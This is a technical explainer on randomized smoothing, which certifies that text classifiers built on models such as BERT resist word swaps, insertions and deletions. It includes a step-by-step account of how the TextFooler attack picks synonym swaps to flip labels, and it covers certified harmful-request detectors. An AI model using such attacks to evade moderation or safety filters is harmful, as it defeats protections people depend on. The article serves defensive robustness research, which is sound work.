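# Randomized smoothing of text classifiers over word and token edits

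## What is being guaranteed, and why do word edits need their own method?

Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that a text classifier's answer will survive small changes to its input. A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists content moderation, fraud detection and spam filtering among the uses, and in all of these somebody may profit from a wrong label. The defender makes many copies of the text, alters each at random by swapping, masking or deleting words, has an ordinary classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, the defender can calculate a number of words, and no attacker who edits that many or fewer can change the result. The defender estimates how often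 each label comes up from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small probability of error, which the defender chooses.

### Attacks that swap a few words

A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, correctly labels the film comment "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" as positive. If "spend" is replaced with "expend", the same classifier labels it negative. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the altered sentence as an example of an adversarial text, which means the same as the original to a human reader but gets a different label from the classifier.

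TextFooler, introduced by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is one of the best-known programs attackers can use to find such swaps. It needs only the labels and confidence scores that the classifier returns, not access to its internals. It first removes each word in turn to measure how far the correct label's score drops, and ranks the words by that drop. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 close synonyms, discards those that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much according to an automatic similarity score, and tries the rest. If a candidate flips the label, the attack ends. Otherwise, the program keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

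*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) tested this attack on a BERT model that classifies IMDB film reviews. The model labelled 91% of the original reviews correctly (its clean accuracy), but only 20.1% of the attacked ones. In the original TextFooler experiments, the attack changed an average of 6.1% of the words to fool BERT on the same kind of review, or about 13 words in a 215-word review. These results are old, as is the model, but attacks of this type keep appearing. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack on a BERT news classifier in which "Senate" replaces "Congress" and "ultimate" replaces "final".

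Adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training data, and it often brings accuracy back up when the attack is run again. But a failed attack shows only that one search procedure did not find a harmful edit, and a better procedure may still find one. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) warns of a "false sense of security" for this reason. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers broke six of nine defenses accepted for a large machine-learning conference in 2018 months before it took place, and another thirteen defenses soon afterwards. For text specifically, *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which adversarial training worked well against the attack it targeted but less well against attacks not used in training.

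### Why nobody can check every edit

The defender could in principle classify every edited text instead of running attacks. But if a sentence has 20 words and each word has 10 synonyms, every position has 11 options, counting the original word, so there are 11^20 possible texts, or about 6.7 × 10^20. A machine that classified a million texts a second would need about 21 million years to check them all.

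Real reviews have even more variants. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted the variants of IMDB reviews permitted by their own, fairly strict synonym rules and found a median of 10^31 and a maximum of 10^271. TextFooler sends about 1,100 queries per review. The two papers use different synonym rules, so the comparison is rough, but an attack that stops after about a thousand queries clearly leaves almost all the variants untested.

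Capping the number of swaps sometimes makes it possible to check every edited text. If the attacker may change at most three of the 20 words, and only to listed synonyms, there are about 1.16 million possible texts, which a defender could check for a single sentence given enough time. But if the attacker can use any word from a vocabulary of 50,000, the three-word swaps alone produce about 1.4 × 10^17 texts. A useful proof therefore has to cover all the edited texts without checking each one.

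### The terms of a guarantee

To prove a guarantee, we must first define what the attacker may do. The *attacker's edit set* is the collection of texts that the attacker may submit in place of the original. For word swaps, it depends on how many words the attacker may change and on each word's *synonym set*, the words that may replace it. For example, suppose that in the sentence "I really like the movie", "really" may become "truly", "movie" may become "film", and the other words have no synonyms. The edit set then has three members, including the original, if the attacker may swap one word, and four if the attacker may swap two.

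A *certificate* is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every text in a stated set of edited texts. If the classifier calls "I really like the movie" positive and holds a certificate for the four texts above, it must also call "I truly like the film" positive. The guarantee holds however skilled the attacker is. *RS-Del* (Huang et al.) assumes an opponent who knows the classifier, the certification scheme and the source of randomness, and who has unlimited computing power. A missing certificate does not prove that an attack exists, because the methods here are conservative and may decline to certify a text even when no attack would succeed.

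There are two common ways to count edits. The *Hamming distance* is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different words, so "I truly like this movie" is at distance 2 from "I really like the movie". The *edit distance* is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Deleting "really" from "I really like the movie" gives "I like the movie", so the edit distance between these two is 1. Their Hamming distance is undefined because their lengths differ.

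Hamming distance and edit distance can differ greatly even when two texts have the same length. If an attacker changes the original to "Honestly I really like the", all five positions hold a different word, so the Hamming distance is 5. But the attacker has only inserted a word at the front and deleted one at the end, so the edit distance is 2. An attacker who can insert words therefore poses a different threat from one who can only substitute them. Huang and colleagues point out in *CERT-ED* that a single inserted word is enough to void a certificate that covers only substitutions.

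The *certified radius* of a text is the largest number of edits for which its certificate holds. *CERT-ED* gives the example of a spam email with a certified radius of 3 in edit distance. An attack program disguised the email by inserting words, but the result was at distance 2 from the original, so the certified classifier was guaranteed to still label it spam. The radius varies by text, so the same classifier may have a radius of 3 for one email and 0 for another.

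The usual measure for a whole test set is *certified accuracy*, the share of test texts that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies against the stated attacker. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and has certificates against three edits for 70 of those 90, its certified accuracy at three edits is 70%. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, no attack within the stated rules can push accuracy below this figure. Accuracy under TextFooler is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might lower accuracy further.

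### Bounding the network, or voting around it

The early certificates for word swaps were deterministic. Jia and colleagues and, in the same year, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues borrowed *interval bound propagation* (IBP) from image classification. A neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. IBP encloses the vectors of all permitted replacements in a region, then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network can reach. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted combination of swaps can change the prediction. Jia and colleagues start from the smallest box around the vectors of a word and its synonyms, while Huang and colleagues, who cap the number of swaps, start from a tighter shape. Both regions also contain points that correspond to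 no word, so the computed ranges are wider than necessary. The network needs special training to keep them narrow, and Zeng and colleagues consider the approach hard to scale to a model as large as BERT.

Randomized smoothing needs nothing from the network except its answers. It comes from image classification, where Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it its standard form. An image is a list of numbers, and the defender makes a noisy copy by adding to each number a random amount from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. An ordinary network, the *base classifier*, labels the noisy copies. The *smoothed classifier* returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image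 closer to the original than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and distance is ordinary straight-line distance. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.64. Two earlier groups, led by Lecuyer and by Li, had proved smaller radii for the same procedure; Cohen and colleagues showed that theirs is the largest that anyone can prove from the two probabilities alone. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, about the size of changing one pixel by half its range. No other certified method had then worked on that benchmark at full resolution.

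Adding Gaussian noise does not work for words. Suppose that "movie" is entry 3,185 in the classifier's vocabulary. Adding 0.4 gives 3,185.4, which does not correspond to any word. Rounding to a whole number does not help, because words with nearby numbers need not be related, and entry 3,186 may be "gravel". Huang and colleagues describe the same problem in *RS-Del* for computer files, where adding fractions to bytes produces a "type mismatch". Gaussian noise also leaves the length of its input unchanged, so it cannot turn a sentence of 20 words into one of 21.

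Adding the noise to the word vectors avoids part of this problem, and Zhang and colleagues do so for some attacks. The radius is then a distance between vectors, so one still has to work out how many changed words it covers. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) say in *AdaptDel* that vector-space certificates for sequences typically fail to cover even the smallest edit distance.

### Random edits in place of noise

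Most smoothing methods for text edit words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. A text's *smoothing distribution* is the probability distribution of its randomly edited copies, and a label's *vote share* is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to one of these copies. Gaussian noise is useful for images because a slightly altered image produces nearly the same noisy copies as the original. Random edits must likewise give a text and its altered version similar smoothing distributions. The more probability the two distributions have in common (their *overlap*), the less an attacker can change the vote shares.

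SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, uses *substitution*. It replaces every word with a random member of that word's *perturbation set*, a list of up to 100 related words that the defender draws up. For example, "I really like the movie" might become "I truly enjoy the film". SAFER assumes an opponent who may change every word, but only to synonyms from a table that the defender also knows. *CluCERT* (2025) uses a similar method for large language models. It masks some words, fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, and takes the majority answer in the same way.

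Zeng and colleagues object that no defender can dictate which synonyms an attacker uses. Attack programs may draw on tables with up to 50 synonyms per word, have a language model generate replacements, or misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, blanks out words at random positions, which is called *masking*. The share of words hidden is the *masking rate*. A masked copy might read "I ___ like ___ movie". Whatever the attacker writes in a masked position has no effect on the base classifier. RanMASK therefore suits an attacker who may write anything in a limited number of positions but cannot change the number of words in the text.

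*Deletion* defends against an attacker who may also insert and remove words. Each word is removed with a fixed probability, the *deletion rate*, and the remaining words close up, so "I really like the movie" might become "I like movie". This works against insertions without inserting any words, because the random edits only have to make the copies of neighbouring texts coincide often enough. Deletion can do this even when the texts have different lengths or differ at every position. For example, "I really like the movie" and "Honestly I really like the" have no word in the same position, but both can shrink to "I really like".

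## How does a vote over random copies become a proof?

Suppose a base classifier labels 85% of a film review's random copies as positive. An attacker will change one word, but the defender doesn't know which word or what will replace it. To certify the review, the defender has to show that more than half of the random copies of every possible altered version would still be labeled positive, without sampling any of those copies. The proof needs only the 85% and the smoothing distribution. Because the defender chose that distribution, they can calculate how likely the original and any altered version are each to produce a given copy.

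### The worst base classifier

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) worked out the argument for finite sets in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. They consider every possible classifier that gives the label to 85% of the original text's random copies, and look for the one whose vote share for that label falls most when the attacker changes the text. The real base classifier is one of these, so its vote share on the altered text is at least as high as the worst classifier's. If the worst classifier's share stays above one half, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change.

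In symbols, let P(z) be the probability that the original text produces the copy z, and P′(z) the probability that the altered text produces it. Let h(z) be 1 if a candidate gives z the label in question and 0 if it does not. A value in between stands for a candidate that labels that copy by a weighted coin toss. If p is the vote share on the original, the task is to

minimize Σ h(z) P′(z), subject to Σ h(z) P(z) = p and 0 ≤ h(z) ≤ 1.

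The sums run over all possible copies, which for a real text are far too many to list. A small example shows why nobody has to list them. Take a language with only five words, "great", "good", "fine", "dull" and "bad", and a review that ends in "good". The defender keeps each word with probability 0.6 and otherwise replaces it with one of the other four, each with probability 0.1. The attacker changes the final "good" to "bad". All the other words are the same in both texts, so they affect P and P′ equally and drop out of the comparison. Only the last word of the copy matters:

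| Last word of the copy | Probability from the original | Probability from the altered text | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| "great", "fine" or "dull" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 |

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability from the original divided by the probability from the altered text. For a candidate with a vote share of 0.95, the copies it votes for must total 0.95 in the second column, and the worst candidate has the smallest possible total in the third. Its votes therefore go to the copies with the highest likelihood ratio first. Copies that end in "good" add 0.6 to the second column and only 0.1 to the third. The middle group adds 0.3 to each. The last 0.05 has to come from copies that end in "bad", which add six times as much to the third column, or 0.3. Any classifier with a vote share of 0.95 on the original therefore has at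 least 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.70 on the altered text, which is above 0.5, so the review is safe. A vote share of 0.85 guarantees only 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, which is too low. The break-even point is about 0.917.

Swapping any one word for any other gives the same table with different words in the first column, so one calculation covers every one-word substitution.

Taking the highest ratios first gives the true minimum. Suppose a candidate gives the label to some copies with ratio 1 but withholds it from some with ratio 6. Moving the label from copies with ratio 1 to equally probable copies with ratio 6, where probability is measured under the original, keeps the vote share on the original the same and lowers the vote share on the altered text. Such a swap is possible for any candidate that doesn't follow the ranking, so only a candidate that follows it can reach the minimum.

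Statisticians know this result as the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which finds the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced an observation. Here the observation is a random copy, and the distributions are those of the original and altered texts. The worst base classifier in effect detects tampering, giving the correct label to copies that look as if they came from the original and a wrong label to the rest. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe the same calculation as a *fractional knapsack problem*. Each copy is an item with weight P(z), and the task is to fill a sack to weight p while keeping the total P′(z) as low as possible. Since part of an item may be taken, it is optimal to start with the items that have the lowest P′(z) per unit of weight. They also show that the procedure recovers the Gaussian radius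 of Cohen and colleagues. For images, the ranking splits the space of noisy copies along a flat plane, and the bell curve gives the probability on each side.

When the attacker changes several words, the defender needs only a few more rows. At each changed position, a copy holds the original word, the attacker's word or some third word. The likelihood ratio depends only on the number of original words minus the number of attacker's words at these positions. In the five-word language, a difference of two gives a ratio of 6² = 36. For r changed words, the difference runs from −r to r, so the copies fall into 2r + 1 groups, one per row. Three changed words give seven groups. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) proved that the number of groups depends on neither the size of the vocabulary nor the length of the input.

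The new grouping made the calculation much faster. Lee and colleagues had sorted copies into as many as (d + 1)² groups for an input with d positions, and for ImageNet photographs the calculation took about four days for each radius and noise level. Bojchevski and colleagues got the same certified accuracies in 2.5 milliseconds. The calculation can be reused for photographs of the same size, but sentences vary in length, and the older grouping would have required a new calculation for each length.

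In practice the defender can only estimate p. The guaranteed vote share never falls as p rises, so the defender can replace p with a lower confidence bound and the certificate remains valid.

### How pessimistic is the worst case?

The bound is *tight*, meaning nobody can prove a higher vote share from the same information, because the worst candidate agrees with everything the defender has measured and so could be the real base classifier. The proof has to allow for this candidate even though a trained network is unlikely to behave like a tampering detector.

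Lee and colleagues measured how often the general argument fails to certify a safe image. They used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, reduced to black and white pixels. The images are small enough for a program to try every change of one or two pixels. With one changed pixel, the smoothed classifier withstood every possible attack on 95.4% of the test images, and the certificate covered 92.1%. With two changed pixels, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%, so about 15% of the images were safe against two-pixel attacks but the general argument could not show it.

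Better certificates require more information about the base classifier. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with decision trees that use each input feature at most once, because they could compute the exact worst case for these trees. On a set of molecules, the exact worst-case vote share was on average 0.36 higher than the general bound after one change and 0.40 higher after two. Chen and colleagues suggest that limits on how sharply a network's output can change might serve the same purpose for language models, but leave this to future work.

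The fractional calculation ignores that a base classifier either gives a copy the label or does not. If h(z) can only be 0 or 1, each copy must be taken whole or left out, and the calculation becomes a *0-1 knapsack problem*, whose solution may give a slightly better guarantee. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm for it, but its running time can grow exponentially, and they use the fractional version in all their certification experiments. For ordinary texts, the fractional guarantee is nearly as good, because there are so many copies, each with so small a probability, that a selection of whole copies can come very close to any fraction.

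### The overlap bound

A simpler bound needs no ranking. For every copy, take the smaller of P(z) and P′(z), and add up the results. The sum is the overlap of the two smoothing distributions. The original's distribution has a further 1 − overlap of probability outside this shared part. At worst, every copy there voted for the correct label and all those votes disappear, so

new vote share ≥ old vote share − (1 − overlap).

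In the five-word language, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. A vote share of 0.95 guarantees only 0.45, so the certificate fails, although the ranking guaranteed 0.70. The overlap bound does not count the votes gained from copies ending in "bad", which become six times as probable after the attack.

The two calculations agree if every likelihood ratio is 0, 1 or infinite. A copy has an infinite ratio if only the original can produce it, and a ratio of 0 if only the altered text can. The worst candidate first includes all the copies with an infinite ratio, which add 1 − overlap to its probability under the original and nothing under the altered text. It makes up the rest of the required probability with copies of ratio 1, which add the same amount under both texts. The result equals the overlap bound, so using that bound does not weaken the guarantee.

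Masking has this property. A copy in which a changed word is still visible can come from only one of the two texts. A copy that hides every changed word can come from both, with the same probability. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, used this to certify images, and their short proof carries over directly to words. Suppose that the defender keeps k of a text's d words, chosen at random, and masks the rest. If the attacker has changed r words, then

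overlap = C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from d. The denominator counts all possible selections of visible words and the numerator counts those that avoid the changed ones. What the attacker wrote, and where, makes no difference.

Suppose each copy of the ten-word review "The plot is thin but the actors are a joy" keeps three words. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible selections. If the attacker changes "joy" to "bore", C(9, 3) = 84 of them omit the changed word. The overlap is 84/120 = 0.70, so the attack can lower the vote share by at most 0.30. If the attacker also changes "thin", only C(8, 3) = 56 selections are unaffected, and the possible loss rises to 0.53. A vote share of 0.85 therefore guarantees 0.55 after one edit, which is still a majority, but only 0.32 after two, so the review has a certified radius of 1.

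With two classes, the guaranteed share has to exceed one half. With more classes this is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the correct label only has to beat the strongest rival. A rival can gain at most 1 − overlap from the attack, so the margin condition is

top share − (1 − overlap) > runner-up share + (1 − overlap).

Suppose a news classifier sorts articles into four topics, and the vote shares are 0.75, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07. If an edit can move 0.30 of the vote, the top label keeps at least 0.45, which is below one half. But the runner-up can reach at most 0.40, so the label is still safe. With only two classes, the runner-up's share is one minus the top share, so the margin condition reduces to the one-half condition. The margin condition requires the defender to estimate several shares at once, which makes each estimate more cautious, but Bojchevski and colleagues still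 got better certificates from it in most of their experiments.

Bojchevski and colleagues also write that the method of Levine and Feizi sacrifices tightness for speed. That is hard to reconcile with the argument above, since the overlap bound is already the best possible for masked copies. In their own experiment, the choice of random edits evidently mattered far more than the choice of bound. They classified papers in a citation network, each described by a long, mostly zero list of features, like a list marking which vocabulary words a text contains. Flipping each entry of such a list with probability 10% removes about a tenth of the words present, but with a vocabulary of 3,000 it also adds nearly 300 that were absent. Levine and Feizi's method certified 2.01 changes on average, and the tight calculation for 10% flips certified 2.03. When Bojchevski and colleagues instead deleted present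 features with probability 80% and added absent ones with probability 1%, the averages rose to 12.65 deletions or 4.94 additions.

### Masking or random replacement

A defender can hide words by masking them or by replacing them with random words from the vocabulary, and the two methods give almost the same guarantee when the vocabulary is large. Suppose each word survives with probability 0.3. Under masking, the overlap after one substitution is 0.7, so the vote share has to exceed 0.80. Under uniform replacement from 50,000 words, the ranking calculation gives a threshold of 0.799986. Uniform replacement has this small advantage because a random replacement can match the word that the attacker changed or inserted, with a chance of about 1 in 70,000 for each word.

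Chen and colleagues proved the general version. For equal vote shares and equal keep probabilities, replacement never certifies a smaller radius than masking, provided that no other word is more likely to appear at a position than the original one. The advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows, except when the vote is exactly unanimous. Under replacement, every text of the right length is a possible copy, so a unanimous base classifier gives them all the same label and no substitution can change the vote. Under masking, copies of the original never show the attacker's words, so unanimity on them doesn't determine the labels of copies that do. This exception has little practical value. If each word survives with probability 0.6 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, replacement can certify one edit where masking cannot, but only if the defender shows that fewer than seven copies in a million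 get a different label.

Assuming equal vote shares also favors replacement, because the base classifier has a harder task under replacement than under masking. In a masked copy such as "I ___ like ___ movie", the blanks show which positions to ignore. In a replaced copy such as "I gravel like seven movie", the classifier has to detect that "gravel" and "seven" are noise, and it cannot do this when a random word happens to fit the sentence.

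Levine and Feizi calculated how much more information about a photograph survives masking than random replacement. They chose settings under which both methods keep about a tenth of the values and need the same vote share, 0.596, to certify a prediction against one changed value. A masked copy carried 116,168 bits of information about the original, and a randomly replaced copy carried about 50,590. The calculation assumes that all images are equally likely, which is not true of real photographs. In experiments, masking certified predictions against a median of 8 changed pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for the random replacement method of Lee and colleagues.

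The gap in information between masking and replacement should be smaller for words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 20% of the words kept, the same formula gives 3.1 bits per position for masking and 2.4 for replacement. Chen and colleagues compared the two on language models that detect harmful requests, and neither was consistently better. The average certified radius with Llama-3-8B was 1.82 for masking and 1.54 for replacement, while with GPT-4o it was 2.00 for masking and 2.02 for replacement.

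### The ceiling on the radius

The ten-word review could not have had a radius of 2 even if every copy had been labelled positive. After two edits the overlap is 0.47, so a unanimous vote guarantees a positive share of only 0.47. The overlap bound certifies a unanimous vote only while the overlap exceeds one half. This threshold is the same with more than two classes, because the runner-up can gain as much as the leader loses.

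If the defender masks each word independently with probability β, all r changed words are hidden with probability β^r, and this is the overlap. The same holds for deletion when the words that the attacker removes and inserts occur nowhere else in the text. The largest radius that can be certified is then the largest r for which β^r is greater than 1.5 minus the vote share:

| Masking or deletion rate | Unanimous vote | Vote share 0.90 | Vote share 0.75 |
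|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 95% | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 99% | 68 | 50 | 28 |

At high masking rates, the ceiling on the number of word changes that can be certified is roughly 0.69 divided by the share of words kept, so doubling it requires halving the number of visible words. Neither a better network nor more random copies can raise this ceiling. A defender who masks half the words cannot certify even one change.

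The ceiling is the same for texts of any length, but short texts are less likely to get near it. At a masking rate of 95%, a 200-word review keeps ten words on average and a 20-word review keeps one. About 36% of the shorter review's copies are completely blank. The base classifier must give all blank copies the same label, so if it labels them negative, a positive 20-word review can have a vote share of at most 0.64. That share certifies only two substitutions, far below the ceiling of 13. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about harmful requests. If a request is recognizable as harmful only from K particular words, the random edits remove all of them in a share β^K of the copies, and those copies cannot contribute correct votes.

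Levine and Feizi's MNIST results show the same trade-off. When they kept 45 of the 784 pixels, the smoothed classifier labeled 96.7% of the images correctly and the median certified radius was 8, against a ceiling of 11. Keeping only 10 pixels raised the ceiling to 52, but accuracy fell to 74.9% and the median radius to 0, because too few copies received the right label. Keeping 100 pixels gave an accuracy of 98.8% but a median radius of 4.

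These ceilings assume that a label needs at least half the votes, but not all published radii use that rule. In the comparison above, Chen and colleagues masked or replaced only 10% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate the overlap after a single edit is 0.1, so a majority vote could not have certified any edits under masking. They obtained radii near 2 because their smoothed detector flags a request as harmful if at least 46 in a million copies look harmful. This lower threshold raises the ceiling to 4 edits at a masking rate of 10%, 7 at 25% and 14 at 50%. In a test where the attacker could change tokens only after a fixed opening, their average radii with Llama-3-8B were 3.87, 6.57 and 12.35, close to these limits.

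The proof is just as valid with a low threshold, but the resulting detector flags a request when as few as 1 in 10,000 votes are harmful, so a harmless request has to produce almost none. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by checking harmless prompts from a standard test set, which they acknowledge does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six of their test configurations, the average certified radius fell to zero for both masking and replacement. Their radii are therefore not comparable with those of a majority vote.

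### Text and images together

The worst-classifier argument also works when an attacker can change two kinds of input at once. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to safety filters that judge a picture together with its caption, focusing on pairs that are harmless separately but unsafe together. The defender randomly replaces words in the caption and adds Gaussian noise to the picture.

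Separate certificates for the text and the image do not guarantee the result when both are changed, because the two attacks reduce the same vote share. Suppose the vote share is 0.80, the text edit alone can remove 0.20, and the image change alone can remove 0.25. Either change alone leaves a majority. If the attacker makes both, the overlaps of 0.80 and 0.75 can combine to 0.60, and the vote share may fall by 0.40, to 0.40.

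Delattre and colleagues therefore rank joint copies of the text and image by likelihood ratio. The random edits to text and image are independent, so a pair's ratio is the text's ratio multiplied by the image's. The image's Gaussian noise varies continuously, which spreads out the few ratios the text alone would produce. This leaves no large groups of tied copies to split, so the defender only has to find one cut-off value for the ratio.

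On 100 pairs, image-only certificates reached an average radius of 3.99 in straight-line distance, and text-only certificates covered an average of 3.26 appended tokens. The joint certificate reached an image radius of 3.76 while also allowing one appended token, and its average text budget was 3.07 tokens. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, that budget fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for the text-only certificate. All these figures use Chen and colleagues' threshold of 46 in a million.

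## How many samples does a certificate cost?

The calculations above treat the vote share as known. For a very short text, the defender can compute it exactly. The ten-word review with three visible words has only 120 masked copies, so the base classifier can label them all. A 200-word review with 20 visible words has about 1.6 × 10^27 masked copies, which is too many to label. The defender therefore labels a few thousand random copies and infers the vote share from the count.

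### The standard procedure

Most smoothing methods for text follow a procedure that Cohen and colleagues set out for images. In RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues apply it to each text like this:

1. Draw 1,000 masked copies, label them, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Draw 5,000 new copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Turn that count into a lower bound on the label's vote share, using the Clopper-Pearson method.
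4. Try 0, 1, 2 and more edits in turn, and return the largest number at which the lower bound still guarantees a majority.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is roughly the smallest vote share that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If x of n copies got the label, the bound is the vote share p at which a label would get x or more votes with probability α, the error rate the defender accepts. For a confidence level of 95%, α is 0.05. At that level, if 3,000 of 5,000 copies agree, the observed share is 0.60 and the bound is 0.5885. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), because a label with vote share p gets all n votes with probability p^n. With α = 0.05, this is 0.9970 for 1,000 copies and 0.9994 for 5,000. No finite sample gives a bound of 1, even if the base classifier would label every possible copy the same way.

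The second sample has to be fresh. Suppose the base classifier is split exactly evenly between two labels, so neither has a majority. In any given sample, each label has a nearly 5% chance of getting enough votes to put its lower bound above one half. A defender who used the same sample to choose the label with the most votes and compute its bound would wrongly certify whenever either label did so, which is nearly 10% of the time. With a fresh sample, the defender chooses the label before counting its votes, so the risk stays at or below 5%.

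Ye and colleagues use a single sample of 5,000 copies in SAFER, but their method requires a larger deduction for sampling error. They bound the error for all labels at once with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws can stray from its expected value. With an error rate of 0.01 and two labels, they subtract 0.046 from the observed margin between the labels, or 0.023 from the winner's vote share. The deduction is the same for a close vote and a unanimous one, whereas Clopper-Pearson would subtract only 0.0009 from a unanimous vote. The loss is modest in practice, since a text with a unanimous vote needs an overlap of 0.523 in SAFER and would need 0.501 with Clopper-Pearson.

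With more than two labels, the one-half condition still needs only the lower bound, as Huang and colleagues note in *AdaptDel*. For the margin condition, splitting α equally between the winning label and a single competing label makes each deduction about a fifth larger. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes partitioning the labels into groups to get intervals with exactly the stated error rate.

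### Abstaining, and what counts as a vote

If the lower bound is one half or less, the defender has not shown that the candidate label has a majority even on the unaltered text. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues then *abstains*, meaning it returns no label. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues always return the label from the first sample, and give it a radius of zero if the certification sample disagrees. Such a label deserves little trust, because a vote of 1,000 copies puts the wrong label ahead about 26% of the time when the true split is 51 to 49.

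A method can also abstain on single copies by discarding those on which the base classifier is unsure, but this can make the certificate wrong without any visible sign. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits the released code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method tested on images. The code drops low-confidence votes and then computes the binomial bound from the remaining votes alone.

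Counting only the retained votes can overstate the guarantee. Suppose a defender draws 5,000 copies and discards 3,000, and 1,900 of the remaining 2,000 are classified correctly. The correct share of retained votes is 0.95, so with an overlap of 0.80 the usual formula appears to guarantee a share of 0.75 under attack. But the attack can affect a fifth of all the copies, including the discarded ones. In the worst case, 1,000 correct votes are replaced by 1,000 wrong ones, leaving 900 correct votes against 1,100 wrong ones. The defender can avoid this error by dividing by all 5,000 copies, treating each discarded copy as a vote for no label, and comparing the winner with its strongest rival.

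### What the confidence level covers

A 95% confidence level means that if the defender repeated the certification on the same text many times, at most 5% of the runs would return a radius larger than the true vote share justifies. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that this guarantees nothing about any individual estimate once it has been computed.

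The confidence level applies to each text separately, not to the whole test set. Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 texts per dataset at 95%, so on average up to 50 of the radii could be too large. The real number is probably much lower, because only a text whose true vote share falls just short of a threshold is at much risk of getting too large a radius. At a masking rate of 90%, the vote shares needed for successive radii are 0.06 to 0.09 apart, and an estimate from 5,000 masked copies is rarely off by more than 0.015.

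A defender who wants all 1,000 radii to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence can divide α by 1,000. This lowers the bounds surprisingly little, from 0.5885 to 0.573 for an observed share of 0.60 and from 0.9994 to 0.9980 for a unanimous vote. Papers on text have nevertheless used higher error rates than papers on images, where Voráček gives 0.001 as the usual rate. Zeng and colleagues and *CERT-ED* used 0.05, and SAFER used 0.01.

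### When more copies help

More copies bring the lower bound closer to the observed share. But a radius is a whole number of words, so it grows only when the bound passes the next threshold. If the defender hides each word independently with probability 90%, the vote share has to exceed 0.60 for one edit, 0.69 for two and 0.771 for three. For a text on which 70% of the copies agree, the results at 95% confidence are:

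| Copies | Lower bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.675 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.689 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.692 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.698 | 2 |

Going from 5,000 copies to 10,000 doubles the radius here because the bound was just below a threshold. Another 90,000 copies don't increase it further. If the true share is close to 0.70, no number of copies will certify three edits.

The masking rate limits how many edits can be certified. When the vote is unanimous, the certificate reaches this limit very early, and further sampling doesn't help. At a masking rate of 90%, the limit is 6 edits, which takes 94 copies to certify. At 95%, it is 13 edits and takes 224 copies, and at 99%, it is 68 edits and takes 612.

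With Gaussian noise, by contrast, the radius has no upper limit. At an error rate of 0.001, going from 1,000 unanimous copies to 100,000 raises the radius from about 2.5σ to 3.8σ. This may partly explain why 100,000 copies per image is standard practice, while the main text methods use about 5,000.

The same difference makes one of Voráček's improvements less useful for text. Clopper-Pearson is slightly too cautious because n copies can produce only n + 1 different counts, so it has to round in the safe direction. If the true share is above α^(1/n), the bound is never too high, and the defender uses none of the permitted 5% error rate. Voráček removes this slack by adding a random number to the calculation, and proves that no valid interval can be tighter. The gain is greatest for nearly unanimous votes under Gaussian noise, but for word edits those votes are usually at the ceiling already.

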